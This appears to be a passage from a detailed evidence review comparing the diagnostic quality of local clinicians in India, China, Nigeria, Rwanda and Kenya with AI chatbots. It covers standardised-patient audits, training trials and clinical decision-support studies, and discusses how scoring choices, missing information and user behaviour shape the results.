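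Their own explanation is that patients suspect doctors of ordering tests to earn commissions, so doctors avoid recommending tests too soon. A gynaecologist in the city of Patna told another researcher that a patient sent straight for expensive tests would leave and never return. She gave some medicine first, asked the patient to come back in three days, and brought up the tests gradually. If many doctors do this, a single visit by an actor makes them look worse than they are, because the researchers never see the second visit. Delaying tests would still be dangerous for a patient with unstable angina.

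### Training untrained providers

The Indian Medical Association opposes training unlicensed providers. In 2016 the head of its Kolkata branch compared it to teaching burglars to steal better. That year, *The impact of training informal health care providers in India*, by Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of such training in West Bengal. Half of the 304 untrained or barely trained providers who wanted to take part got a free course of 72 sessions over nine months, and the rest had to wait until the study ended. The course covered basic anatomy, common illnesses, when to refer patients and how to avoid harmful practices.

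Three to six months after the course ended, actors visited both groups describing chest pain, breathing trouble or a child's diarrhoea. Neither the teachers nor the providers knew which conditions the researchers would use, so they couldn't prepare for them. The untrained group managed 52% of cases correctly and the trained group 60%. The estimated gain was 7.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 15.5, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate.

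Doctors at the area's public clinics did better than the untrained group by 14.7 points, but the gap is imprecise because there were only 11 such clinics. The trained providers attended 56% of the sessions on average and closed about half of the gap. Das and Chowdhury's team estimates that providers who completed the full course would close almost all of it. Dividing the trained providers' 7.9-point gain by 0.56 gives a similar result, about 14 points, but this assumes that the people who skipped sessions would have learned as much as those who came.

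The course did not reduce the use of unnecessary medicines, which stayed at 70% according to LSHTM. The rate was higher among the public doctors, at 88%. So patients in these villages were more likely to get the right care from the public doctor than from the untrained provider, but also more likely to get drugs they didn't need.

Banerjee and colleagues later analysed the same trial and found that patients' unnecessary spending fell by 19%. The apparent conflict with the first paper arises because the two measure different things. The later paper counts everything a patient paid as wasted if the provider treated the illness wrongly, so more correct treatment reduces waste even if providers hand out as many useless pills as before.

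The later paper also found that the course had little or no effect on what providers knew. They did more of what they already knew how to do. Banerjee and colleagues think the well-publicised course made patients trust the providers more, which made them more willing to pay for a proper examination. The evidence that patients became more willing to pay is thin, because the estimated rise in prices was imprecise. But if this explanation is right, giving a provider better information, whether through a teacher or an AI assistant, may change little unless patients also trust the provider enough to follow the advice.

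### Tuberculosis clinics and drug shops

Tuberculosis makes a good test because official guidelines state what a provider should do about a long cough. For *Tuberculosis diagnosis and management in the public versus private sector* (2022), Daniels, Shah and colleagues sent actors on 807 visits to public facilities and private doctors in Mumbai. The private doctors all had medical degrees. Some actors described a typical first case. Others described a cough that had returned after they stopped treatment early, a sign that the disease may resist the usual drugs.

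Public facilities handled 75% of the visits correctly under national guidelines, which call for a sputum test, and private doctors handled 35% correctly. The researchers also applied a standard that accepted a chest X-ray for the first kind of case but required a drug-resistance test for the second. By that standard, private doctors handled 67% correctly and public facilities 51%. Both standards are medically defensible, so an evaluator's choice of "ideal answer" can determine which clinic looks better, even before an AI assistant is added to the comparison.

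Many people with a cough go to a drug shop first. Satyanarayana, Kwan and colleagues (2016), in *Use of standardised patients to assess antibiotic dispensing for tuberculosis by pharmacies*, sent actors to pharmacies in Delhi, Mumbai and Patna. The right response was to send the customer to a doctor without selling antibiotics or steroids, which can delay the diagnosis. When the actor only described symptoms, pharmacies did this in 13% of visits and sold antibiotics in 37%. When the actor also showed a positive test for tuberculosis, they responded correctly in 62% of visits and sold antibiotics in 16%. None sold the standard tuberculosis drugs, whose misuse can lead to drug resistance. The pharmacies seem to have been poor at suspecting tuberculosis from symptoms, though fairly good at responding once a customer had a diagnosis.

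Evidence on drug sellers and healers elsewhere is patchier. *What Is the Role of Informal Healthcare Providers in Developing Countries?*, a 2013 review of 122 articles, found 29 that measured the quality of care. Only five of those compared informal providers with the formal sector, so most of this research doesn't show whether a patient would get better care at a formal clinic. India has no nationwide data on quality, according to *Two Indias*, and researchers have hardly studied its southern states with these methods, so the rates from Madhya Pradesh are not a reliable guide to care at a clinic in Kerala.

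### Errors in richer countries

Hardeep Singh, Ashley Meyer and Eric Thomas estimated in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014) that about 5% of American adults, or roughly 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They thought about half of these errors could cause harm.

This 5% isn't directly comparable with the Indian figures, and it doesn't mean that American doctors are right 95% of the time. The American estimate comes from medical records and counts cases where the doctor missed a chance to make the diagnosis. It covers adults with all sorts of complaints, many easy to diagnose, while the actors in India each presented an illness that took some questioning to identify. American care is very probably better, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

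### What a clinic adds to advice

Besides giving advice, clinic staff can listen to a patient's chest, take her blood pressure, run a test, hand over a drug or arrange a transfer to hospital. Typical providers in Madhya Pradesh listened to the chest in only about half of the asthma visits, but a person at home with a phone can't easily do it. All the public clinics and about four in five of the private ones dispensed medicines on the spot, whereas a patient who is advised by an assistant to use an inhaler still has to find one.

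The strongest evidence that good clinic staff save lives comes from Nigeria. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports an experiment, run with the government, in 180 areas that each had a public health centre. A third of the centres received a newly qualified doctor for about a year, a third received another mid-level worker, such as a nurse or midwife, and a third received no extra staff. The second group shows the effect of adding a worker without a doctor's training.

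Where a doctor arrived, deaths in the first week of life fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or about 20%. An extra mid-level worker brought no measurable fall. Babies benefited most when the doctor had been there for more of the pregnancy, which makes a coincidence less likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Okeke reports that even doctors near the bottom of their group on clinical tests scored about as well as mid-level workers near the top of theirs. So a lack of knowledge was causing deaths in these health centres, whereas many of the Indian doctors already knew what to do.

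Some of the original estimates were borderline statistically significant. McManus, Richardson and colleagues (2023) re-ran the analysis with different methods in *A Replication of "When a Doctor Falls from the Sky"*. They found effects of similar size and concluded that the original margins of error were too wide.

The size of the effect is still a little puzzling. The new doctors raised the share of women who saw a doctor during pregnancy by about 22 percentage points. If only those women's babies had benefited, their death rate would have had to fall by about 3 points to produce the 0.7-point fall across the whole community, but only about 3.6% of babies were dying before. The doctors probably helped other patients too. The heads of the health centres said the doctors had improved their colleagues' skills and introduced better ways of managing patients. They said this less often about the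 extra mid-level workers.

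## Do AI assistants give better answers than local clinicians to the same questions?

In three studies, chatbots gave better answers than local clinicians, usually by a wide margin. Two studies in China had actors describe symptoms such as chest pain to clinicians and gave chatbots the same stories. The third, in Rwanda, put health workers' questions to both chatbots and clinicians. In the Chinese studies, the chatbots also recommended many more unnecessary tests and medicines than the clinicians did.

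### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients onward. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 of them and asked each to record at least 60 questions about typical patients over three weeks. At a one-day workshop, the workers learned to describe the patient and any relevant history, say what they thought was wrong and what they had done about it, and then ask their question. They sent in 7,143 recordings in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, didn't follow the format or lacked facts a clinician would need, leaving 5,609.

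Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of these questions, and five language models answered the same ones. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions, likely harm and understanding of local conditions. The doctors couldn't settle their disagreements about 18 questions, so the results cover the other 506.

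On the questions in English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.53. The weakest model scored 3.99, still higher than the clinicians. Gemini outscored the GPs by 0.83 points on average and by at least 0.38 on every measure, so the GPs averaged about 3.7.

The doctors judged 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. One model, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in that language. The other four scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

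A model's answer cost about a third of a US cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues paid $3.80 for a nurse's answer and $5.43 for a GP's, which they think is more than a real service would pay. They also point out that checking the models' answers would be expensive. If every community health worker in Rwanda asked one question each working day, the models' answers would cost roughly $66,000 a year. Having doctors check them all would cost more than $13 million, even at a tenth of the raters' fee.

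### Did the Rwandan clinicians have a fair chance?

The clinicians wrote about 270 answers each. They earned a fixed fee per answer and stopped once the group had passed a shared target of 5,000, so they had more reason to write quickly than to write well. The GPs' scores are consistent with hurried writing, averaging 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important.

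The raters compared all six answers to a question side by side, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which one a person had written. Hiding this might not have helped much. In the paper's sample question, a health worker has taken a distressed woman away from a genocide commemoration and asks how else to help her. The clinician replies in one paragraph that the woman may have post-traumatic stress disorder and needs a psychiatrist. Gemini's answer has several headed lists, with a breathing exercise, advice not to ask about the genocide, and places to refer her. A rater could easily guess which answer the clinician wrote. But Gemini's answer is also more useful to someone who has to act before a psychiatrist is available, so the raters may have had good reason to prefer longer answers. Time pressure may not explain the whole gap either, since physicians with unlimited time also scored below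 the model in OpenAI's comparison.

A bigger problem for judging what a chatbot would add is that health workers wouldn't realistically get the clinicians' answers without one. The researchers collected those answers to simulate the advice a worker might get "if such a 'tele-advice' service existed". Without such a service, a worker presumably relies on her own judgement, asks a colleague or sends the patient to a health centre. The recordings contain some evidence of this, because the format included what the worker had done, but the doctors didn't score those decisions. If the decisions were usually worse than the clinicians' advice, the study understates what a good chatbot could add. If they were mostly sound, even an excellent answer would often make no difference.

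We also can't infer from a lead of 0.83 points how many patients would get better treatment. The lead is an average over 11 measures, and a rare but dangerous mistake would hardly affect it.

### Actors with chest pain and asthma in Henan

The Chinese studies used standardised patients with known illnesses to measure how often each adviser made the correct diagnosis. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* reports an experiment in Henan province, central China. Actors playing patients with unstable angina or asthma made 248 visits to primary care physicians, and took the same cases to GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The physicians diagnosed 30.6% of the cases correctly. GPT-4o's first diagnosis was right in 76.2% of its consultations and DeepSeek R1's in 87.5%.

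The results differ greatly between the two illnesses, which the averages don't show. The table also gives the results when a correct diagnosis counts wherever it appears in the answer.

| Adviser | Angina: first diagnosis correct | Angina: any diagnosis correct | Asthma: first diagnosis correct | Asthma: any diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56.5% | 56.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 100% | 71.8% | 89.7% |
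| DeepSeek R1 | 78.2% | 100% | 96.8% | 98.4% |

The physicians recognised more than half of the angina cases but almost none of the asthma cases, perhaps partly because the patients were healthy actors. A physician who listened to an actor's chest would have heard clear lungs, which counts against asthma in someone who says the wheezing has been bad all week. A real patient might have wheezed in the consulting room. The chatbots had only the actor's words, and the main complaint in the script was two years of wheezing and coughing.

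The answer key also counted "myocardial ischemia" as a wrong answer for angina. Myocardial ischemia is the shortage of blood to the heart muscle that causes angina, so a physician who gave that diagnosis had understood the problem. These issues probably explain some of the chatbots' lead, but it's hard to believe they explain a gap of 67 points or more on asthma.

The Henan physicians were not unusually bad. In a nationwide Chinese sample of 393 visits, physicians diagnosed only 19.3% of cases correctly. The Henan physicians also asked more of the essential questions than those in the national sample, but they ordered unnecessary tests in 33.1% of visits, compared with 6.1% in that sample.

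### How a list of diagnoses raises the score

A scoring rule that accepts any list containing the correct diagnosis rewards long lists. Suppose chest pain has five equally likely causes, and a program picks among them at random. If it names one cause, it will be right 20% of the time. If it names three, the list will include the right one 60% of the time. If it names all five, it will score 100% without using any information about the patient.

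If an answer counts as correct when any of its diagnoses is right, GPT-4o scores 63 points above the Henan physicians and DeepSeek R1 scores 69 points above them. If only the first diagnosis counts, these leads shrink to 46 and 57 points, and for angina alone each lead shrinks by about half. Chatbots tend to give several possible diagnoses, while the physicians scored the same under both rules, which suggests that they usually gave one.

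Comparing first diagnoses is fairer, but it undervalues a good list of possibilities. Doctors also keep several possibilities in mind, and a patient who reads that her pain could come from her heart or her stomach may sensibly go to hospital to find out, though she may also decide that it's her stomach. For a dangerous illness, scoring the advice on what to do next would be more informative. In the Henan study's sample consultation, DeepSeek R1 advised an actor playing a patient with angina to go to hospital as soon as possible, which was good advice wherever angina came in its list.

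### ERNIE Bot in 384 consultations

In *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024. They wrote 64 versions of a patient that differed in age, gender, wealth, insurance and place of residence, and ran each version three times for angina and three times for asthma, for a total of 384 consultations. The chatbot included the correct diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and gave it first in 55.5%. It included at least one suitable medicine in 94.3%.

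ERNIE Bot asked very few questions, covering only 20% of the essential checklist items. For asthma it covered only 5%, but still included the right diagnosis 78% of the time. The opening complaints seem to have provided much of the information needed for the diagnosis. A chatbot that guesses well from an opening complaint could still miss a second illness it never asks about.

In February 2025, the researchers sent actors on 40 visits to primary care physicians in Luohe, a city in Henan, and ran the same cases 40 times each with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In the table, any correct diagnosis counts. The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows the largest share of consultations that could have been faultless, meaning the patient got a correct diagnosis, a correct medicine and nothing unnecessary.

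| Share of consultations with | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Luohe physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 25% |
| At least one correct medicine | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| An unnecessary test | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 35% |
| An inappropriate medicine | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60% | 20% |
| No fault, at most | 8.1% | 7.5% | 0% | 10% |

A patient in Luohe would have been far more likely to get a correct diagnosis from any of the three chatbots than from a typical local physician. With only 40 visits, the physicians' true rate of correct diagnosis could be anywhere from about 11% to 39%, but even 39% is well below the chatbots' rates. Counting only its first diagnosis, ERNIE Bot was right more than twice as often as the physicians.

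All four did badly under the ideal-answer standard. DeepSeek R1 never gave faultless care because it recommended an unnecessary test every time, and the physicians may have given faultless care slightly more often than the chatbots. This result resembles those of the earlier audits in India, China and Kenya, where at most 2% of visits met a similar standard. But the standard is a poor guide to choosing an adviser, because a needless blood test counts as much as missed heart disease.

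The two Chinese studies aren't fully independent. They used nearly identical scripts for the same two illnesses, and the sample consultation in the Henan study also took place in Luohe. Together they provide good evidence about angina and asthma in one part of China but much weaker evidence about skin infections, pregnancy or a child's fever.

### Unnecessary tests and medicines

The larger Henan study also found excess tests and medicines. In an analysis that left out some consultations, GPT-4o was 43 percentage points more likely than the physicians to recommend an unnecessary test, and DeepSeek R1 was 48 points more likely. For inappropriate medicines, the differences were 47 points for GPT-4o and 39 for DeepSeek R1. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, a University of Melbourne article on the ERNIE Bot study, gives antibiotics and expensive CT scans for asthma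 as examples of unnecessary care. Antibiotics can have side effects, and a family that pays for its own care may not be able to afford the scan.

The chatbots' long lists explain part of this. The Luohe physicians prescribed an average of 0.65 medicines per visit, while ERNIE Bot suggested about four and the other two chatbots between five and six. Suppose that each medicine on a list has the same chance *q* of being inappropriate, independently of the others. The chance that a list of *n* medicines contains at least one inappropriate medicine is then

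1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q* is 20%, a single medicine is inappropriate 20% of the time, but a list of four contains at least one inappropriate medicine 59% of the time, and a list of six does so 74% of the time. An adviser who lists more medicines can therefore score much worse per consultation without being any worse per medicine. Si and colleagues found that the share of individual tests and medicines that were unnecessary was about the same for the chatbots as for the physicians, but a patient who buys everything on a longer list is still more likely to buy something unnecessary.

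But patients may not buy everything a chatbot suggests, because its suggestions aren't prescriptions. In the sample consultation from Henan, DeepSeek R1 warned the actor not to take any medicine without a doctor's approval. The actor then asked it to recommend medicines, and it named nine, including one as a substitute for another and one for high blood sugar "if needed". Counting these as nine prescriptions would overstate what a careful patient would take, though a frightened patient with a pharmacy nearby might ignore the warning.

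Patients who don't ask for medicines may get different advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment with real patients at a Chinese hospital, found that its chatbot routinely cautioned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, but readily recommended tests. So the overtesting may be more typical of ordinary use than the overprescribing.

The scoring of medicines also makes the physicians look worse than they were. In Luohe, they gave a correct medicine in 10% of visits. In the larger study the figure was 35.4%, but the margin of error implies that this covers only 65 of the 248 visits, presumably those where the physician prescribed something. As a share of all visits, it would be about 9%. In many of the other visits, the physician may have ordered a test first or sent the patient to a hospital, and the Henan study's list of correct treatments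 for angina includes referral. The chatbots' near-perfect scores for medicines therefore don't show a 90-point lead in treatment.

Researchers can also disagree about which tests are necessary. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), the working-paper version of the ERNIE Bot study, lists an examination of the coronary arteries as essential for angina. The Henan study's checklist leaves that examination out but recommends a blood test for heart damage, which isn't on the other list. The same advice could therefore score higher in one study than in the other.

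Whether chatbots overprescribe by local standards depends on the place. The physicians in Luohe gave inappropriate medicines in 20% of visits, compared with 57.8% for ERNIE Bot. In the West Bengal training trial, however, both untrained providers and public doctors gave unnecessary medicines more often than ERNIE Bot did. This comparison is rough because the cases and scoring rules differed, but a chatbot with ERNIE Bot's record might well reduce overprescription in West Bengal.

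ERNIE Bot also suggested more medicines to wealthier patients than to poorer ones with the same symptoms, an average of 4.45 compared with 3.73. Its diagnoses were no more accurate for the wealthier patients.

### Actors give clearer answers than patients

In the sample consultation, DeepSeek R1 replied to the actor's complaint with eight groups of questions, and the actor answered almost all of them in one message. He said the pain was on the left and sometimes in the left arm, felt like a heavy weight, lasted 20 minutes and came on at rest, with sweating and shortness of breath. He smoked 20 cigarettes a day, and his brother had coronary heart disease. A medical student could probably have made the diagnosis from that message.

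Real patients are rarely as thorough as actors who have memorised a script. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes research in which people often left out facts that a chatbot needed for the diagnosis, and small changes in wording often led to very different advice. The physicians in the Chinese studies also benefited from the actors' clear answers, but they had to ask for them one at a time during a visit. A chatbot can ask all its questions at once, and an actor won't skip half of them as a real patient might.

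The Rwandan questions had a similar advantage. Nurses had already removed more than one in five, partly because some lacked necessary facts, but a real service would receive those too. Neither the clinicians nor the models could ask follow-up questions, as a nurse on the telephone routinely would. All three studies therefore measured only the accuracy of answers to set questions. Measuring accuracy in actual use requires trials with ordinary users.

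### Newer models

Every model in these studies is well behind the best ones available in late 2026. *New study suggests AI is starting to outperform doctors* (Sze, May 2026) reports on research in which newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, beat doctors on complex diagnostic cases. That research doesn't compare the models with the clinician a villager would otherwise see. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Google's test of its diagnostic chatbot AMIE with patients at an American primary care clinic.

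DeepSeek R1 correctly diagnosed textbook angina and asthma in all 40 of its consultations in the Luohe comparison, so newer models can hardly do better on those cases. They have much more room to improve on which tests they recommend. DeepSeek R1 diagnosed more accurately than ERNIE Bot but recommended unnecessary tests at least as often, so a more accurate model won't necessarily recommend fewer of them. A repeat of the comparison with current models would be more informative if it used harder cases and calculated what following all the advice would cost a patient.

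## Do better answers lead to better decisions and better health?

A patient benefits from a correct answer only if she understands the part that matters, acts on it, and would have fared worse otherwise. Some people drop out at each step. In an invented example, an assistant gives the right answer to 90 of every 100 sick people, 60% of those 90 understand the part that matters, and 70% of those who understand it act on it. About 38 people then do the right thing. If most of them would have recovered anyway, and acting changes the illness for only one in ten, about four of the original 100 end up healthier. People also drop out at each step when the advice comes from a clinic or a website, so an assistant that is much more accurate than those sources can improve health only slightly more than they do, or no more at all.

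### What people concluded after using a chatbot

The British experiment by Bean and colleagues measured the first steps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults to imagine being the patient in one or two scenarios. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

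The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their usual sources. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, to compare the models' accuracy on their own with accuracy when people used them.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
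| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | At most about 48% | About 43% |

The 48% is calculated from an odds ratio: the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the chatbot users' rate was at most 34.5%. The control group also named more relevant conditions per answer, about 0.6 compared with 0.4 to 0.5, and was better at spotting the most serious ones.

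The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group". That is too favorable, because they were clearly worse at naming conditions.

The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, so the control group's better grasp of the possible causes didn't lead to better decisions. Someone who correctly suspects gallstones may still not know how soon to see a doctor. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models weren't especially good at choosing the next step either. If every participant had copied the model's choice, the share who chose correctly would have risen from about 43% to 56%, a useful gain but much smaller than one might expect from the 94.9%.

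### Where the right answers went

The models gave about a quarter fewer right answers in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, because they had less information. While talking to users, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

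In the most worrying pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care. The researchers present this as an example of models' inconsistency. But only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign. So GPT-4o may have responded sensibly to the difference, though a good doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began.

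The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing symptoms. In one conversation, a model gave a British user part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, so participants kept at most about half of the good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 39% were on it, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, which rewards longer lists, as it did in the Chinese comparisons of chatbots with physicians. A user who was given three possibilities and sensibly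 wrote down only the most likely one could lose the point.

Tests without human users didn't predict these problems. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the relevant exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

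### Would a newer model close the gap?

The three models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether people using them will also do better. I expect progress on the first problem, because models can be trained to prompt users for missing information. In the Henan study, the actor already got eight groups of questions from DeepSeek R1. The second problem depends more on how a model presents its answer. If a reply accurately lists three conditions without saying which matters most, the user still has to decide that, which is the hardest part.

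The result also depends on the quality of the control group's sources, and many people in that group relied on the NHS website. In a country without a site like that in the local language, people using the same chatbots might have done better than those using their usual sources. The participants were also all paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary illness. People in real pain would probably try harder, though they might also be too frightened to describe it well.

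### Physicians who consult a model

Physicians know which symptoms to report and can recognise a bad suggestion, so less of a model's accuracy should be lost when they use it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the university LUMS, found a large gain in diagnostic reasoning. Sixty licensed physicians took a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to recognise its errors. The researchers then randomly gave half of them GPT-4o and the usual online resources, and the other half only the usual resources. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Experts graded their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

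Of the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained physicians didn't match its accuracy when they had its help. But the physicians using GPT-4o did better than the model alone in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

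LUMS concludes that access to AI isn't enough without training. That may be true, but the trial can't show it, because everyone took the course. Testing it would have required a third group with GPT-4o and no training.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the nearest thing to such a group, an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Pakistani physicians may have gained so much more because they were trained, or because they started about 30 points lower and had more room to improve. The cases and models also differed, so we can't tell from these two trials which reason matters most.

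Other results fall in between. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of the advice also matters. Neither a model's standard output nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved physicians' accuracy in radiology, but some other formats worked better.

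All of these trials used written or simulated cases, which already contain most of the facts a clinician would have to discover with a real patient.

### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, automatically sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes typing in an important part, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can choose to read, and red for a serious concern that she has to acknowledge before continuing. Penda made these checks automatic after officers used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

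*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians checked a sample of the notes for errors. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%.

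Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, but this is also where notes are least reliable as evidence of care. If the tool reminds an officer to write down a question she has already asked, the raters will see one error fewer although the patient got the same care. A wrong drug in the record is stronger evidence of a real error. Over the study, the share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, probably because they both became better clinicians and learned how to write notes that avoid alerts.

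In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study's researchers came mostly from Penda and from OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Their raters were independent but still had the problem of judging care from notes alone.

### Who should judge a care plan?

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much the verdict on AI assistance depends on the judge. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with health workers who had a three-year diploma. For each of 660 patients, a health worker held a consultation, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it, and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards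 graded both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

After getting the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them give better care.

The on-site physicians mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (36% instead of 38%) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. Prejudice against AI doesn't seem to explain these ratings, because the physicians could guess which plan was the revised one somewhat better than chance and tended to rate a plan higher when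 they thought AI had helped with it.

Three senior academic doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients, including the on-site physician's own notes, and judged the plans. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The table compares the two sets of judges on the same patients.

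| | Academic reviewers, from the notes | On-site physicians, after examining the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in the revised plans | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer (could be chance) |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

An evaluator who hired only the academic reviewers would have reported a clear success. The reviewers could judge whether a plan fitted the symptoms in the notes, but only the on-site physicians could see a symptom that nobody had written down. A language model that comments on a note works from the same limited record as the reviewers, so it is well placed to make the note look better to them.

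But the on-site physicians weren't necessarily right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model had prompted the health workers to treat. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term danger better, while the on-site physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else wouldn't keep taking the pills. The physicians also missed cases of anaemia. About 11% of the patients the researchers considered for anaemia had it, and the physicians hadn't ordered a test for most of them.

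Laboratory tests don't depend on anybody's opinion, although they covered only three conditions. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more tests for urinary infection, and one extra test of each kind was positive. They ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, which was an improvement. But treatment for the three conditions didn't become clearly more accurate.

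In these evaluations, I put most weight on test results and what later happens to patients, then on the judgment of a clinician who has examined the patient, and least on that of someone who has only read the notes. The academic reviewers' ratings are still useful for dangers that take years to appear. Both Penda's 2025 result and the chatbots' high scores on the Rwandan health workers' questions depend on ratings by people who never met the patient.

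The Nigerian data also show why so much advice had so little effect. The model suggested almost four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so they were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad. In one case, the model advised a health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

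Missing information explained only part of the problem. When the researchers reran the model with the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

The study's baseline is the same health worker without the model, which suits a rural clinic where nobody else is available. But the health workers said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician had it not been for the study. For those patients, the realistic alternative was a physician's care, and the health worker's plans usually fell short of that both with and without the model.

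### Did Penda's patients get healthier?

Only one of these studies, a second trial at Penda, was designed mainly to measure patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the officers treated 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to decided which cases counted as failures.

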